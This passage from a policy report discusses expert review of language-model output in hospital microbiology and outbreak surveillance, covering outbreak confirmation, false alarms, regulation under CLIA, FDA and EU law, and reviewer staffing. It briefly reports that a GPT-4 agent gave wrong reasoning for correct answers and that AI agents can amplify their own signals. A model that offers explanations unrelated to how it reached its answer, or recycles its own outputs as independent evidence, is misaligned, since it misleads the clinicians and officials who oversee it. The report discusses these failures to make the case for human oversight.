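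The article also summarises studies with measured results. In one, machine learning warned of outbreaks about five days earlier than traditional thresholds and detected all of them, compared with 71% for the thresholds. The summary gives no false-alarm rate for either method, and a system can detect every outbreak by raising the alarm very often. Yang and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many false alarms that they start to ignore real ones.

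### How to confirm an outbreak

Suppose a language model reads a hospital's records and flags an outbreak of carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in intensive care, because four patients have tested positive in two weeks. Each step of the review could show that this finding is wrong.

| Step | Question | What could mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory confirmation | Are there really four patients with this microbe? | A testing error, or one patient counted twice |
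| Genome comparison | Are the isolates closely related? | Poor sequences, or a resistance gene that moves between strains |
| Time and place | Could the patients have shared a source? | Missing bed moves, or an exposure that every patient had |
| Other explanations | Could something else produce this pattern? | Contamination, more testing or chance |
| Action | What would stop further cases? | A plausible source that nobody has tested |

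The laboratory starts by repeating the identification and the susceptibility test, preferably with a second method. It also checks whether it has recently changed its tests or started screening more patients, since either can increase the number of positive results without any change in the bacteria.

A bioinformatician then checks the quality of the sequences before comparing them. Ang and colleagues list established tools for this, including CheckM, which estimates how complete a genome is and whether it contains DNA from another organism. If the genomes are very different, the patients probably did not pass the same strain to one another. But resistance genes can travel on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to each other, so one outbreak can include unrelated strains or even different species. A model that receives only a comparison of the main genomes could wrongly dismiss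 such an outbreak.

The epidemiologist compares admission dates, beds, procedures and equipment. Looking at patients who did not become infected also helps. A ventilator model used by all four infected patients would mean little if everyone else in intensive care had used it too.

Nearly identical genomes don't rule out contamination. If a technician accidentally transfers bacteria from one sample to three others, all four genomes will match almost perfectly. The reviewer should ask whether the laboratory processed the samples on the same day, or with the same equipment or batch of reagents. Contamination becomes more likely if the patients have no symptoms and new samples from them are negative.

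A cluster can also arise by chance, especially when software monitors many places at once. Suppose a hospital tracks five microbes on 50 wards, and each ward has an average of one case of each microbe every two months. The probability of three or more cases of one microbe on one ward in a month is only about 1.4%. But there are 250 combinations of ward and microbe, so the hospital should expect three or four such clusters every month by chance. A reviewer who sees only the flagged ward can't take this into account, so the alert should include the number of combinations the software searched.

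If the evidence supports an outbreak, the team chooses measures that fit the likely source and checks whether new cases stop. Investigators often have to act before the source is confirmed, which is acceptable as long as they say the source is only probable and keep looking.

### Two false alarms

Both of these false alarms came from ordinary laboratory methods, without a language model.

For the 2015 study of DNA from the New York subway, researchers swabbed surfaces in stations across the city, sequenced all the DNA they found and matched the fragments to known organisms. A few fragments matched the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and news outlets reported that the subway contained traces of both. The city's health department disputed the interpretation. The researchers later corrected the paper to say they had no evidence that either microbe was present.

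The sequencing had worked, but a matching fragment was weak evidence of a dangerous microbe. Common soil bacteria share much of their DNA with the anthrax bacterium, so a short fragment may not distinguish them. There was also no sign of illness among passengers to support the finding. A language model given the list of matches could easily write the same alarming sentence. To prevent that, a microbiologist should look for DNA that only the dangerous species has and try to confirm the result with another method before the microbe is named in a public report.

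The second case shows how much disruption a false alarm can cause. In 2006, staff at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire developed persistent coughs, and a rapid genetic test suggested whooping cough. The hospital tested nearly 1,000 employees and kept them off work until their results came back. More than 130 tested positive. More than 1,000 people received antibiotics, several thousand were vaccinated, and the hospital took some beds out of use.

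The laboratory could not grow the whooping cough bacterium from the patients' samples, and months later the hospital told its staff that the outbreak had been a false alarm, known as a pseudo-outbreak. The rapid test was probably picking up something else, and each new positive result seemed to confirm the outbreak because everyone already expected whooping cough. An accurate summary of those results would have been just as misleading. The first few patients should also have been checked with a different kind of test.

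The hospital's early caution was still reasonable, because whooping cough can kill babies and culture takes days. Keeping a few coughing employees at home while waiting for cultures would have caused little disruption. The disruption grew because the response expanded faster than evidence of an outbreak accumulated.

### Acting while the review is under way

How certain a hospital needs to be depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *B* the harm avoided by acting now instead of after the review, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting now is worthwhile if

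*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which means that *p* has to be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that moving a patient to a single room causes 1 unit of harm if the alert is false and prevents 20 units if it is real. The hospital should move the patient if the alert has more than about a 5% chance of being real. If closing a ward causes 30 units of harm when the alert is false and prevents 60 when it is real, the threshold is 33%. In the earlier example of a model that screens news for a rare event, only 16% of alerts were correct, which would justify moving the patient but not closing the ward.

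Hospitals and health agencies can agree on the rules before an outbreak starts. The time limits below are examples, and a fast-moving disease would need shorter ones.

| Action | Who can start it | Time limit for review | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single room, gloves and gowns, extra cleaning | Ward staff, on an unreviewed alert | 12 hours | Precautions continue and a deputy takes over the review |
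| Testing other patients on the ward | Infection control team | 24 hours | Testing continues and a deputy takes over the review |
| Closing a ward | Microbiologist and epidemiologist together | 4 hours | The medical director decides |
| Warning the public or recalling a product | Microbiologist and epidemiologist at the health agency | 24 hours | The head of the agency decides |

Each time limit needs a named reviewer on call, because an alert sent to a shared inbox may have no one responsible for it. It equally needs a rule for what happens when time runs out, because otherwise a missed deadline could leave a patient in isolation for weeks or delay a necessary warning indefinitely. Even reversible measures have drawbacks, since patients in isolation may see staff less often and single rooms are scarce. Each precaution should therefore have an end date unless someone renews it.

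Closures and public warnings need signatures from both a microbiologist and an epidemiologist because different kinds of error can cause a false alarm. The microbiologist confirms that the laboratory finding is right and that contamination is unlikely. The epidemiologist confirms that the cases are plausibly linked and that the proposed action would help. Each should sign only for the part they have checked. If both approve the whole report, each may assume that the other has checked the difficult part.

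Joint approval also makes delays more likely. If two specialists can each respond in time to 90% of alerts, independently of each other, both can do so for only 81%. Giving each an equally available deputy raises this to 98%. Health agencies may still need extra staff when several alerts arrive together.

### Deadlines under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, also limit how long a review can take. They require each country to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that an event may be an international emergency, the country has to notify WHO within 24 hours. A national agency that took three days to approve a model's draft before starting its own assessment could miss the 48-hour deadline.

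The regulations also cover unofficial reports, including news that software finds. WHO has to assess such a report and try to verify it with the country concerned before acting on it. When WHO asks for verification, the country has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledge the request. It can say what the laboratory has found, what remains uncertain and when it expects more results. It does not have to confirm or rule out an outbreak in that time.

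This two-step approach suits language models well. A model could gather the known facts for the first reply within minutes, and an epidemiologist could check that short list much faster than a full account of the outbreak, leaving the conclusions for later. Speed is likely to matter more in future, since WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. A review that begins only after the report is finished would use up much of that time.

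### Labelling provisional findings

People who receive an unreviewed finding need to know that it is provisional and what would change it. For the four patients in intensive care, the hospital could write:

"Provisional, 3 March, 14:00. Four patients have tested positive for carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* since 18 February. We do not yet know whether the cases are connected. Use contact precautions. Genome results are due on 6 March, and the on-call microbiologist will update this notice by then."

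The first number is a laboratory finding, the connection is an open question, and the precaution applies either way. The word "outbreak" is left out because readers may remember it after forgetting that the finding was provisional.

The label should stay attached when software copies the finding into another system. Yang and colleagues warn of circular reporting, in which AI agents pick up and amplify their own signals. For example, a model might flag a local news story, a health agency might issue a provisional notice about it, and a second model might count the story and the notice as two independent sources. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where information came from. A reviewer should count original observations, such as separate patients or laboratory results, not the documents that mention them.

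If the review rules out an outbreak, the agency should send a correction to everyone who received the provisional notice. It should also mark the entry in the surveillance database as rejected instead of deleting it, so that analysts can see why the numbers changed.

### Keeping a record of dismissed signals

A false alarm attracts attention, but an outbreak that a reviewer wrongly dismisses may go unnoticed for weeks. Agencies should therefore record each dismissed signal, who dismissed it, why, and what new evidence would justify reopening it. Software can then search these records whenever a new signal arrives. One unexplained case of pneumonia in a village may not justify an investigation, but a third case in the same district might, even if different analysts dismissed the first two.

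The record should also include articles that the software filtered out before anyone saw them. Random checks of these articles are not enough to find rare outbreaks. In South Korea, screening reduced nearly 100,000 articles to 425 events. If an agency checked 600 rejected articles from a similar collection and found no missed outbreaks, up to about 0.5% of the rest, or roughly 500 articles, could still report one.

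Working backwards from confirmed outbreaks is more efficient. For each one, the agency can search its records for earlier signs and find out whether the software missed them or an analyst dismissed them. If the software missed them, it may need new sources or a lower alert threshold. An analyst may have wrongly dismissed them because the evidence was poor or there were too many alerts. This method finds only outbreaks that someone eventually detected, so it still underestimates how many the system misses.

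The same records can help an agency test a new model. Past outbreaks are a poor test on their own, because a language model's training data may include accounts of them and their outcomes. Yang and colleagues recommend "prospective shadow testing", in which the agency runs the model alongside the existing system without releasing its alerts. The agency can then compare the model's alerts with what analysts found independently.

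Shadow testing can take a long time to establish how often a model misses outbreaks. If a country had ten confirmed outbreaks in a year and the model caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Several countries could get a clearer estimate sooner by pooling their results, provided that they used the same model version and the same definition of an outbreak. Until the miss rate is clearer, an agency could use the model to find additional signals, but it would have little basis for using it to filter out signals before analysts see them.

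## What do laws and professional standards require?

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires a microbiologist to approve each interpretation that a language model writes. The main rules hold a person or an organisation responsible for the whole system, and mostly let the laboratory decide which outputs someone must read before release. Professional bodies recommend closer involvement, but their recommendations are not binding. Individual countries and US states can set stricter rules. Some uses, including a health agency's internal chatbot, fall outside nearly all of these rules.

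### What a US laboratory director has to do

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) apply to almost every US laboratory that tests human specimens to help diagnose, prevent or treat disease. For high-complexity testing, the regulations require the laboratory director to ensure that reports include the information needed to interpret them, and that doctors can consult someone about what a result means for a particular patient. The laboratory must also have a clinical consultant who is either a licensed doctor or qualified to direct the laboratory. The consultant must be available for these consultations and shares the director's duty to make reports interpretable.

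Neither of them has to read every report. CLIA requires the director to set out in writing what each member of staff may do and whether a supervisor or the director must review results before they go out, but it leaves the decision about review to the director. The rule is about people, so it doesn't strictly cover a language model. But a director who let a model release comments without a similar written decision would have trouble explaining that to an inspector. Directors can delegate their duties, but they remain responsible for them.

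CLIA is much more prescriptive about cytology, the examination of cells for signs of cancer. A senior specialist must confirm every Pap test that a technologist reads as abnormal, and the laboratory must recheck at least 10% of those read as negative. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces CLIA to negligent laboratory practices in the 1970s and 1980s and says that its cytology rules aimed to reduce missed diagnoses. US law therefore already has one example of combining individual review of positives with a partial check of negatives, but it has no equivalent for resistance profiles or blood culture comments.

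CLIA also requires laboratories to test their methods before use. ADLM, the professional association for laboratory medicine, wrote a letter offering laboratory practice as a model for AI oversight. The letter lists accuracy and reproducibility among the minimum checks for a test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. The GPT-4 agent in Zurich would have had a problem with reproducibility, because its answers varied between runs. It is less clear whether a model that only comments on a finished result counts as part of the test and so needs these checks.

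Under an older rule, a laboratory that sends a specimen elsewhere for testing may not revise the other laboratory's results, or any information that bears directly on their interpretation. A laboratory could unintentionally break this rule if it uses a model to summarise the outside report for the ward and the model changes "possible" to "probable".

### The request for information of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs CLIA, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the public for information on how to update the CLIA regulations. The request was not a proposed rule and changed nobody's duties. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2026) thinks it could lead to the biggest update since CLIA became law.

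According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026), the six-page notice begins at 91 FR 43586 in the Federal Register, and the AI questions are on page 43588. The docket number is CMS-3485-NC.

The first of the two most relevant questions concerns AI in postanalytic interpretation, the work that follows the measurement. According to an AI-generated summary in Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026), the agencies want to know where such software fits in the testing process and how laboratories verify it. The second question concerns facilities that handle only data, described in the notice as companies that "only process analytical data or provide specialized data interpretation". The agencies ask for comments after inquiries about whether these companies need a CLIA certificate.

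A company that receives a hospital's MICs and returns a written interpretation would be one of these facilities. If it needed a certificate, it would also need a qualified director responsible for its interpretations. Otherwise, the hospital's director would be solely responsible for a system that the company controls and can change.

The comment period closed on 14 September. According to Sundling, the American Society for Clinical Pathology expected a deregulatory proposal to follow. By 19 October, ADLM (2026) was opposing a proposed CMS rule that would let doctoral scientists direct high-complexity laboratories without board certification. No proposal on the AI questions appears to have followed. The proposed rule still matters for AI because, where review is not compulsory, the quality of oversight depends on the director's judgement. According to CMS, the existing personnel rules require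 the continuing education that counts towards qualifying as a director to cover the director's responsibilities. That education would be an obvious place to teach directors how to validate a model.

Congress could also settle part of the question through the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, a bill to amend CLIA's rules on tests that laboratories develop themselves. According to the AI-generated summary in Discoveries in Health Policy's post on the request, the bill would expressly cover patients' digital laboratory data and software run outside the laboratory, and would require a review of the CLIA rules at least every five years.

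### How professional bodies responded

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) took the firmest position on who interprets test results. In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), it says that pathologists, not AI-enabled devices, interpret diagnostic tests, and that AI can't be responsible for decisions about patients. CAP calls pathologist oversight of laboratory AI essential, but its published summary does not specify whether a pathologist must approve each output. The wording also fits microbiology poorly, since many of the people best qualified to interpret a resistance profile are doctoral scientists, not pathologists. CAP represents pathologists, who have an interest in keeping this work.

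CAP's second and stronger argument is that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A laboratory can measure a model's accuracy on its own isolates without knowing how the model works, but it needs the vendor's help to find out whether the test cases were in the training data or whether the model has changed since the test. Requiring vendors to disclose those two things would be more useful to a microbiologist than requiring them to publish the model's inner workings.

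The College of American Pathologists (CAP) does not want the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) expanded much, and it asks regulators to keep the rules technology-neutral. But in separate, undated comments, CAP argued that complex algorithms used to generate a test result are part of high-complexity testing and belong under CLIA, with requirements for the staff responsible. The two positions are compatible if existing rules already cover such algorithms, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has just asked whether they do.

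In its reply to the request, ADLM (2026) recommended holding AI to the same standards of expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as other laboratory testing. The laboratory would then be accountable for the system, but no one would have to sign every report, because CLIA does not require a signature on every conventional result.

The main dissent comes from CMS itself, which argued in its proposed payment rules for 2027 that software that analyses existing test results does not perform a laboratory test, because the testing and interpretation have already happened. On this view, organisations without a CLIA certificate could do the analysis. ADLM replied that the software's calculation often can't be separated from the test, because different methods give different values for the same substance and someone has to know which method produced the number. It asked CMS to withdraw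 the proposal and first decide how to regulate these organisations. AABB (2026), the blood and transfusion association, also urged CMS not to finalise the change, partly because it could shift costs to patients and providers.

ADLM's examples come mostly from pathology and chemistry, but microbiology has one too. A susceptibility result of "I" still means "intermediate" in a laboratory that follows the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, but not in one that follows EUCAST. A company that received only the letter could give a doctor the wrong advice. ADLM concedes that one test on CMS's list is an exception, so it claims only that most such analyses belong in the laboratory.

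CMS's reasoning also applies to only some uses of AI. If the analysis is separate because interpretation has already taken place, a model that summarises a microbiologist's finished report would fall outside CLIA, but one that writes the first interpretation would not.

The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) responded to the request by asking that CLIA be the only federal regime for procedures that laboratories develop themselves, citing a court ruling that these are not medical devices. In return, it proposes that CLIA explicitly require laboratories to establish clinical validity, meaning that a result accurately reflects the patient's condition. This would add a meaningful requirement for AI interpretation, because a model can read every MIC correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. But the evidence AMP would accept ranges from clinical trials to case studies, so the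 requirement could be easy to meet.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which has 36,000 members, wrote to a Senate committee in 2024 about the regulation of clinical tests, but it does not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 request. That leaves pathologists and chemists to speak for microbiology, which has its own problems, such as expiring breakpoints.

### When the FDA treats the software as a medical device

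In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals from US device regulation if it meets four conditions. The FDA explains these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Unlike the conditions, the guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency is likely to apply them. The examples below are this report's interpretation of the conditions, not FDA decisions.

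| Condition | A model that probably meets it | A model that probably fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a test instrument | Reads typed MICs | Reads photographs of disk diffusion plates |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Uses the species, MICs and a guideline | Works from a sequencer's raw output |
| Supports a health professional's decisions | Suggests options to the treating doctor | Sends advice directly to the patient |
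| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice | Shows the MIC, the breakpoint and the guideline passage | Gives only a conclusion, or advises in an emergency |

Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt. The fourth is the most relevant to expert review, but it concerns what the software allows users to do, not whether they do so. A product can qualify even if every doctor who uses it accepts its advice without checking it. The FDA does not require a person to approve each output for the product to stay exempt.

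Language models make this condition harder to apply. A rule-based system can show the rule it followed, but a language model's stated reasons may not be how it reached its answer. In Zurich, the GPT-4 agent gave wrong arguments for some of its correct answers. The measurements and the breakpoint table are therefore a better basis for independent review than the model's explanation.

The FDA is also likely to treat software meant for time-critical decisions as a device, because the professional may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that advises on antibiotics for a patient with sepsis could well fall into this category. The 2026 guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

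If the software is a device, the developer may need FDA authorisation before selling it. Authorisation does not release the hospital from its CLIA duties or determine who reviews the output. Whether software is a device depends partly on its intended use. A general chatbot that its developer does not promote for diagnosis or treatment is usually not a device, even if a microbiologist uses it to interpret an antibiogram.

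### Europe's rules on diagnostics and AI

In the EU, software that interprets laboratory results for a medical purpose usually counts as an in vitro diagnostic device. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation sorts these devices into four risk classes, from A to D. An independent body must assess devices in classes B to D before they go on sale, and a commercial model that interprets resistance would probably be in one of those classes.

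A hospital that builds its own system can avoid the outside assessment if it meets certain conditions. For example, it may not transfer the system to another organisation, and its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules. From the end of 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A diagnostic device is high-risk if it needs the outside assessment, so a hospital's in-house model would probably not be high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

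This is close to the definition of expert review used here, except that the Act does not require anyone to use the power to reject an output on every occasion. The Act goes further in one field. When certain systems identify a person remotely from a face or another biometric feature, at least two people generally have to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for diagnostics.

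The high-risk duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, makes 2 August 2028 the latest start date for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 the latest for most other high-risk uses. A further proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices and diagnostics from the direct scope of these duties. A hospital that signs a multi-year contract for such a system should therefore ask the vendor for the oversight features now rather than rely on the Act to require them.

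EU data protection law comes closer to a right to human judgement. People can generally object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A doctor who considers a laboratory report before choosing a drug makes the decision, so the rule would not normally apply, but it might if the ward followed the output automatically. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

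### What ISO 15189 adds

ISO 15189:2022 comes closest to requiring someone to review each result. It generally requires authorised staff to review results before release and, where appropriate, compare them with clinical information and earlier results. These staff need not be clinical microbiologists. However, the standard also allows automatic release under the conditions described earlier.

So a laboratory must use either review by a person or a validated set of rules. Such rules are manageable for a model that picks from approved comments, but much harder to write for one that produces free text. Until someone solves this problem, having a person review each interpretation is the easier way to comply.

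The standard also calls for laboratories to offer advice on choosing tests and interpreting results. A chatbot might give some of this advice, but the laboratory remains responsible for meeting its users' needs.

ISO 15189 is voluntary unless a law or funding rule requires it. France requires medical laboratories to be accredited to it, Australia ties public funding for pathology tests to accreditation, and the EU's diagnostics regulation makes the standard a condition for most in-house devices. Most US laboratories are regulated under CLIA instead, and ISO 15189 is optional for them.

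### Who is liable when a reviewed report is wrong?

In the US, liability for a wrong report depends mainly on state negligence law. The patient has to show that someone fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. A microbiologist who approved a false "susceptible" result without looking at the MIC could be liable. The hospital could be liable for its employee's mistake, and for choosing an unsuitable model or giving reviewers too little time. Claims against the developer are less predictable because US courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

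A reviewer who approves a report is not automatically liable for it, and a hospital can still be liable if nobody reviewed it. A signature does change the evidence, however. If the record shows that a microbiologist opened a complicated report for four seconds before approving it, the signature may hurt the defence more than it helps. The record can also count against a reviewer who overruled a correct draft, because the patient's lawyer can point to the right answer in the hospital's own files. These risks do not justify keeping poorer records, but they are reasons not to require signatures from people who have no time to review.

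EU law on developers' liability will soon be clearer. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

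Under the directive, a developer's liability is also not reduced because someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability for a defective model just because a microbiologist approved its output, though it may be able to recover part of the cost from others under national law. Claims against the microbiologist or the hospital will still depend on each country's rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

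### Uses that fall between the rules

The regimes were built around specimens, products and patients, so they cover some uses of the same model and not others.

| Use | CLIA | FDA device rules | EU high-risk duties, once they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's model drafts comments on its own results | The director answers for the report | Depends on the four conditions | Likely for a commercial product, unlikely for an in-house one |
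| A company interprets data without seeing the specimen | Under discussion | Depends on the four conditions | Likely |
| A doctor pastes a result into a general chatbot | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| Hospital staff use a model to count infections | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| A health agency's internal chatbot summarises outbreak reports | No | Usually not | Usually not |

A doctor who uses a chatbot to interpret a laboratory result still has a professional duty to the patient, and privacy law limits what the doctor can paste into the chatbot. But no laboratory director has validated the model for this purpose, and the laboratory may never learn that the doctor got a second interpretation of its result.

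Even fewer rules apply to the health agency's chatbot. It doesn't examine specimens or advise on individual patients, although a wrong summary could affect thousands of people. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for the country's response but do not specify who must check a model's output. In the US, a White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health and safety. An outbreak model at the CDC could qualify if officials acted mainly on its conclusions, but a tool that only shortlists articles for analysts probably would not. The memorandum does not cover state and local health departments.

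Whether CLIA applies can change during an investigation. Surveillance testing that returns no results for individual patients is generally outside CLIA. But if an agency then tells a hospital that a particular patient carries carbapenemase-producing bacteria, it is reporting a patient's result, and the laboratory that produced the result needs a CLIA certificate. An agency that uses a model to interpret surveillance genomes should therefore decide in advance who will confirm a finding before anyone reports it to a hospital.

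EU law gives agencies one reason to have a person check what they publish. Under the AI Act's transparency rules, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule would cover a public outbreak bulletin but not an internal briefing that officials used in deciding to close a market.

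## Who does the reviewing, and how can it be paid for?

A laboratory that reviews only its riskiest outputs and a small sample of the others may need about one reviewer working each day, while full review would need four. Even one can be hard to find, because the US, the UK and most poorer countries are short of qualified people, and training new ones takes years. Some ways of paying for review also reward people for rushing it.

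### How many reviewers there are

The main US figures on laboratory staff come from a survey of managers that the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) runs every two years, which had 1,027 responses in 2024. AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2024 Vacancy Survey* (2025) reports that vacancy rates were lower than in 2022 but higher than before COVID-19, and ranged from 7.7% in cytogenetics to 28.5% in anatomic pathology. ASCP's *AI, Retirements, and Staffing Gaps* (2025) reports that retirements had risen in 10 of the 17 departments surveyed and that the most common operational challenge was adapting to AI. Around the time of the pandemic, about 80% of US microbiology laboratories had vacant posts. ASCP's next survey closed on 31 May 2026, according to AABB's *ASCP Extends Deadline for 2026 Vacancy Survey* (2026).

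Infectious disease physicians are scarce too, and most US counties have none. In 2024, 316 doctors matched with training programmes in adult infectious diseases, up from 303 the year before, according to Healio's *2024 ID fellowship match reverses post-pandemic declines, officials say* (2024). In 2025 the number fell to 272, and more than half of programmes did not fill their places, according to the specialty's two US professional societies, IDSA and PIDS (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Infectious disease fellowships see decline in applicants, filled spots* (2026) reports 447 positions and 319 applicants for the 2026 training year, so at least 128 positions could not be filled.

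In the UK, 15 to 20% of posts for consultant microbiologists and virologists were vacant, according to LabMed's *New guidance strengthens pathway for consultant clinical scientists in microbiology and virology* (2025). The Royal College of Pathologists (2026) found that only 10% of the infection specialists who answered its 2025 census considered their services adequate and sustainable, and only 16% worked in departments with no vacancies. People in struggling departments may have been more likely to respond, but the vacancy rates also suggest a staff shortage.

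The UK has plenty of people who want to become clinical scientists. The Healthcare Infection Society's *Infection Prevention and Management in the UK* (2026) reports 675 applications for five training posts in 2024. The UK would therefore fill more posts quickly if they were funded, whereas US infectious disease programmes would first have to attract more applicants.

Poorer countries have a more basic shortage. In 2022, the African Society for Laboratory Medicine and its partners reported that only 1.3% of some 50,000 medical laboratories in 14 African countries did any bacteriology. Not all of these laboratories, about 650 in total, could test for drug resistance.

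WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) gives the latest global figures, from a survey that 183 countries completed. Only 36% said they had a national reference laboratory equipped to test a selected set of bacteria and fungi, while the target for 2030 is 80%. A country can count towards the 36% even if its district hospitals grow no cultures.

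In November 2026, WHO released a prioritised catalogue of diagnostic tests and step-by-step methods for diagnosing bacterial and fungal infections to help close the gap. A laboratory could give these methods to a language model as reference documents. But a model has nothing to interpret until someone has grown and tested the microbe, so many hospitals would probably benefit more from a technician and a steady supply of agar plates than from a model or a reviewer.

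### A staffing example

Suppose a laboratory's model produces 400 outputs a day, and an expert takes four minutes to review each one and has 6.5 hours a day for reviewing. Reviewing every output would take 1,600 minutes, or 26.7 hours, which is about four people's work. If the experts instead reviewed the riskiest 20% and a random 5% of the rest, they would read 80 + 16 = 96 outputs. That would take 6.4 hours, which is about one person's work.

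| Assumption | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% and 5% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes per output | 26.7 hours (4.1 people) | 6.4 hours (1.0) |
| Ten minutes per output | 66.7 hours (10.3 people) | 16 hours (2.5) |
| Ten minutes for the riskiest, four for the others | 34.7 hours (5.3 people) | 14.4 hours (2.2) |
| Outbreak with 200 extra high-risk outputs, four minutes each | 40 hours (6.2 people) | 19.7 hours (3.0) |

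It is probably most realistic to assume ten minutes for risky outputs and four for the others, because a suspected carbapenemase takes longer to check than a comment on a negative culture. Selective review then needs two people a day instead of one, but it still cuts the work by more than half.

The 200 extra outputs in an outbreak increase the total, and therefore the work of full review, by half. They triple the work of selective review, because all of them fall into the high-risk group. A laboratory that staffs for an ordinary day would therefore run short of reviewers when a mistake could affect the most people.

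All these figures are for people at work on a given day. After weekends, leave, training and sickness, a full-time employee works perhaps 220 days a year, so covering one position every day of the year takes 365 / 220, or about 1.7 employees. Full review at four minutes an output therefore takes about seven employees. Selective review takes just under two, or nearly four if the riskiest outputs take ten minutes each.

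Night cover depends more on availability than on hours of work. Reviewing ten urgent outputs at ten minutes each would take less than two hours, but a reviewer has to be reachable all night. In a laboratory with two reviewers, each would be on call every other night, which few people would accept for long. If four such laboratories shared a rota, each reviewer would be on call one night in eight.

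UK standards give some idea of how large these demands are. The British Infection Association's *Best Practice Standards for the delivery of NHS Infection Services* (2021, revised April 2026) recommends 6 to 10 "programmed activities" a week for ward liaison, telephone enquiries, clinical advice and laboratory authorisation, plus 2 to 4 for similar work with primary care. A programmed activity is normally four hours of a consultant's time, which makes the total 32 to 56 hours a week. By comparison, selective review at four minutes an output would take 45 hours over seven days.

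The association's numbers are based on experience, not on studies, and some of the review would replace authorisation work that microbiologists already do. Even so, if a hospital introduced review without adding staff, it could use up the time its microbiologists spend phoning the ward, and they often learn information from those calls that was missing from the model's input.

### Where reviewers could come from

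The most obvious reviewers are a hospital's own microbiologists, provided that it gives them protected time, meaning hours in the job plan that managers can't reassign to other work. But few have hours to spare. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025) found that 60% of UK consultants in pathology work beyond their contracted hours in a typical week. The trade magazine The Pathologist reported that only 5% of pathologists said their contracted hours were enough to meet all clinical demand, and that unpaid overtime was the most common way to deal with the excess. Microbiologists who review drafts in unpaid time at the end of the day will probably do it quickly.

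Regional hubs can pool work from hospitals that are too small to keep a reviewer busy. England is grouping its laboratories into 29 networks, which already brings much of the testing together. But the British Infection Association warns that consolidation has separated laboratory staff from the doctors they advise. It concludes that every acute hospital trust needs infection specialists on site, because hubs can't always deliver core services, such as ward rounds and bedside consultations, remotely. Distance matters less for checking a draft against a set of MICs, as long as the reviewer can reach the ward by phone.

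Hospitals can also share consultants. Rotherham's hospital had trouble recruiting microbiologists, so its pathology network created two joint posts with the infectious diseases unit in Sheffield. The consultants switch between the two sites every two months. Rotherham has since appointed another microbiologist, and the Healthcare Infection Society reports that other hospitals and trainees want to copy the arrangement. A reviewer who spends part of the year on the wards would also know how doctors there use reports. The society gives no data on whether patients did better.

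With remote sign-out, a specialist elsewhere approves the report. The UK already runs similar national advice services. One helps doctors interpret susceptibility results for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and another gives 24-hour advice on travellers who return with a fever. Both handle problems too rare for any single hospital to employ its own expert, and a service for unusual resistance profiles could work the same way.

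The best evidence that remote specialists can change treatment comes from a randomised trial at 15 small hospitals run by Intermountain Healthcare in the US. Antibiotic use did not fall significantly in hospitals with only basic support, which included a telephone line to infection specialists. In hospitals with the most intensive programme, specialists also reviewed microbiology results and had to approve restricted drugs, and use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell by about a quarter. The programme had several parts, so the trial can't show how much the review of results contributed, but it suggests that routine expert review of cases works better than waiting for a doctor to call.

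Laboratories that use remote work also need to decide how to supervise the staff who remain on site. In their July 2026 request for information on CLIA, US agencies asked about observing laboratory staff remotely to assess their competence, particularly in rural laboratories (Rural Health Information Hub, *Request for Information; Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations*, 2026).

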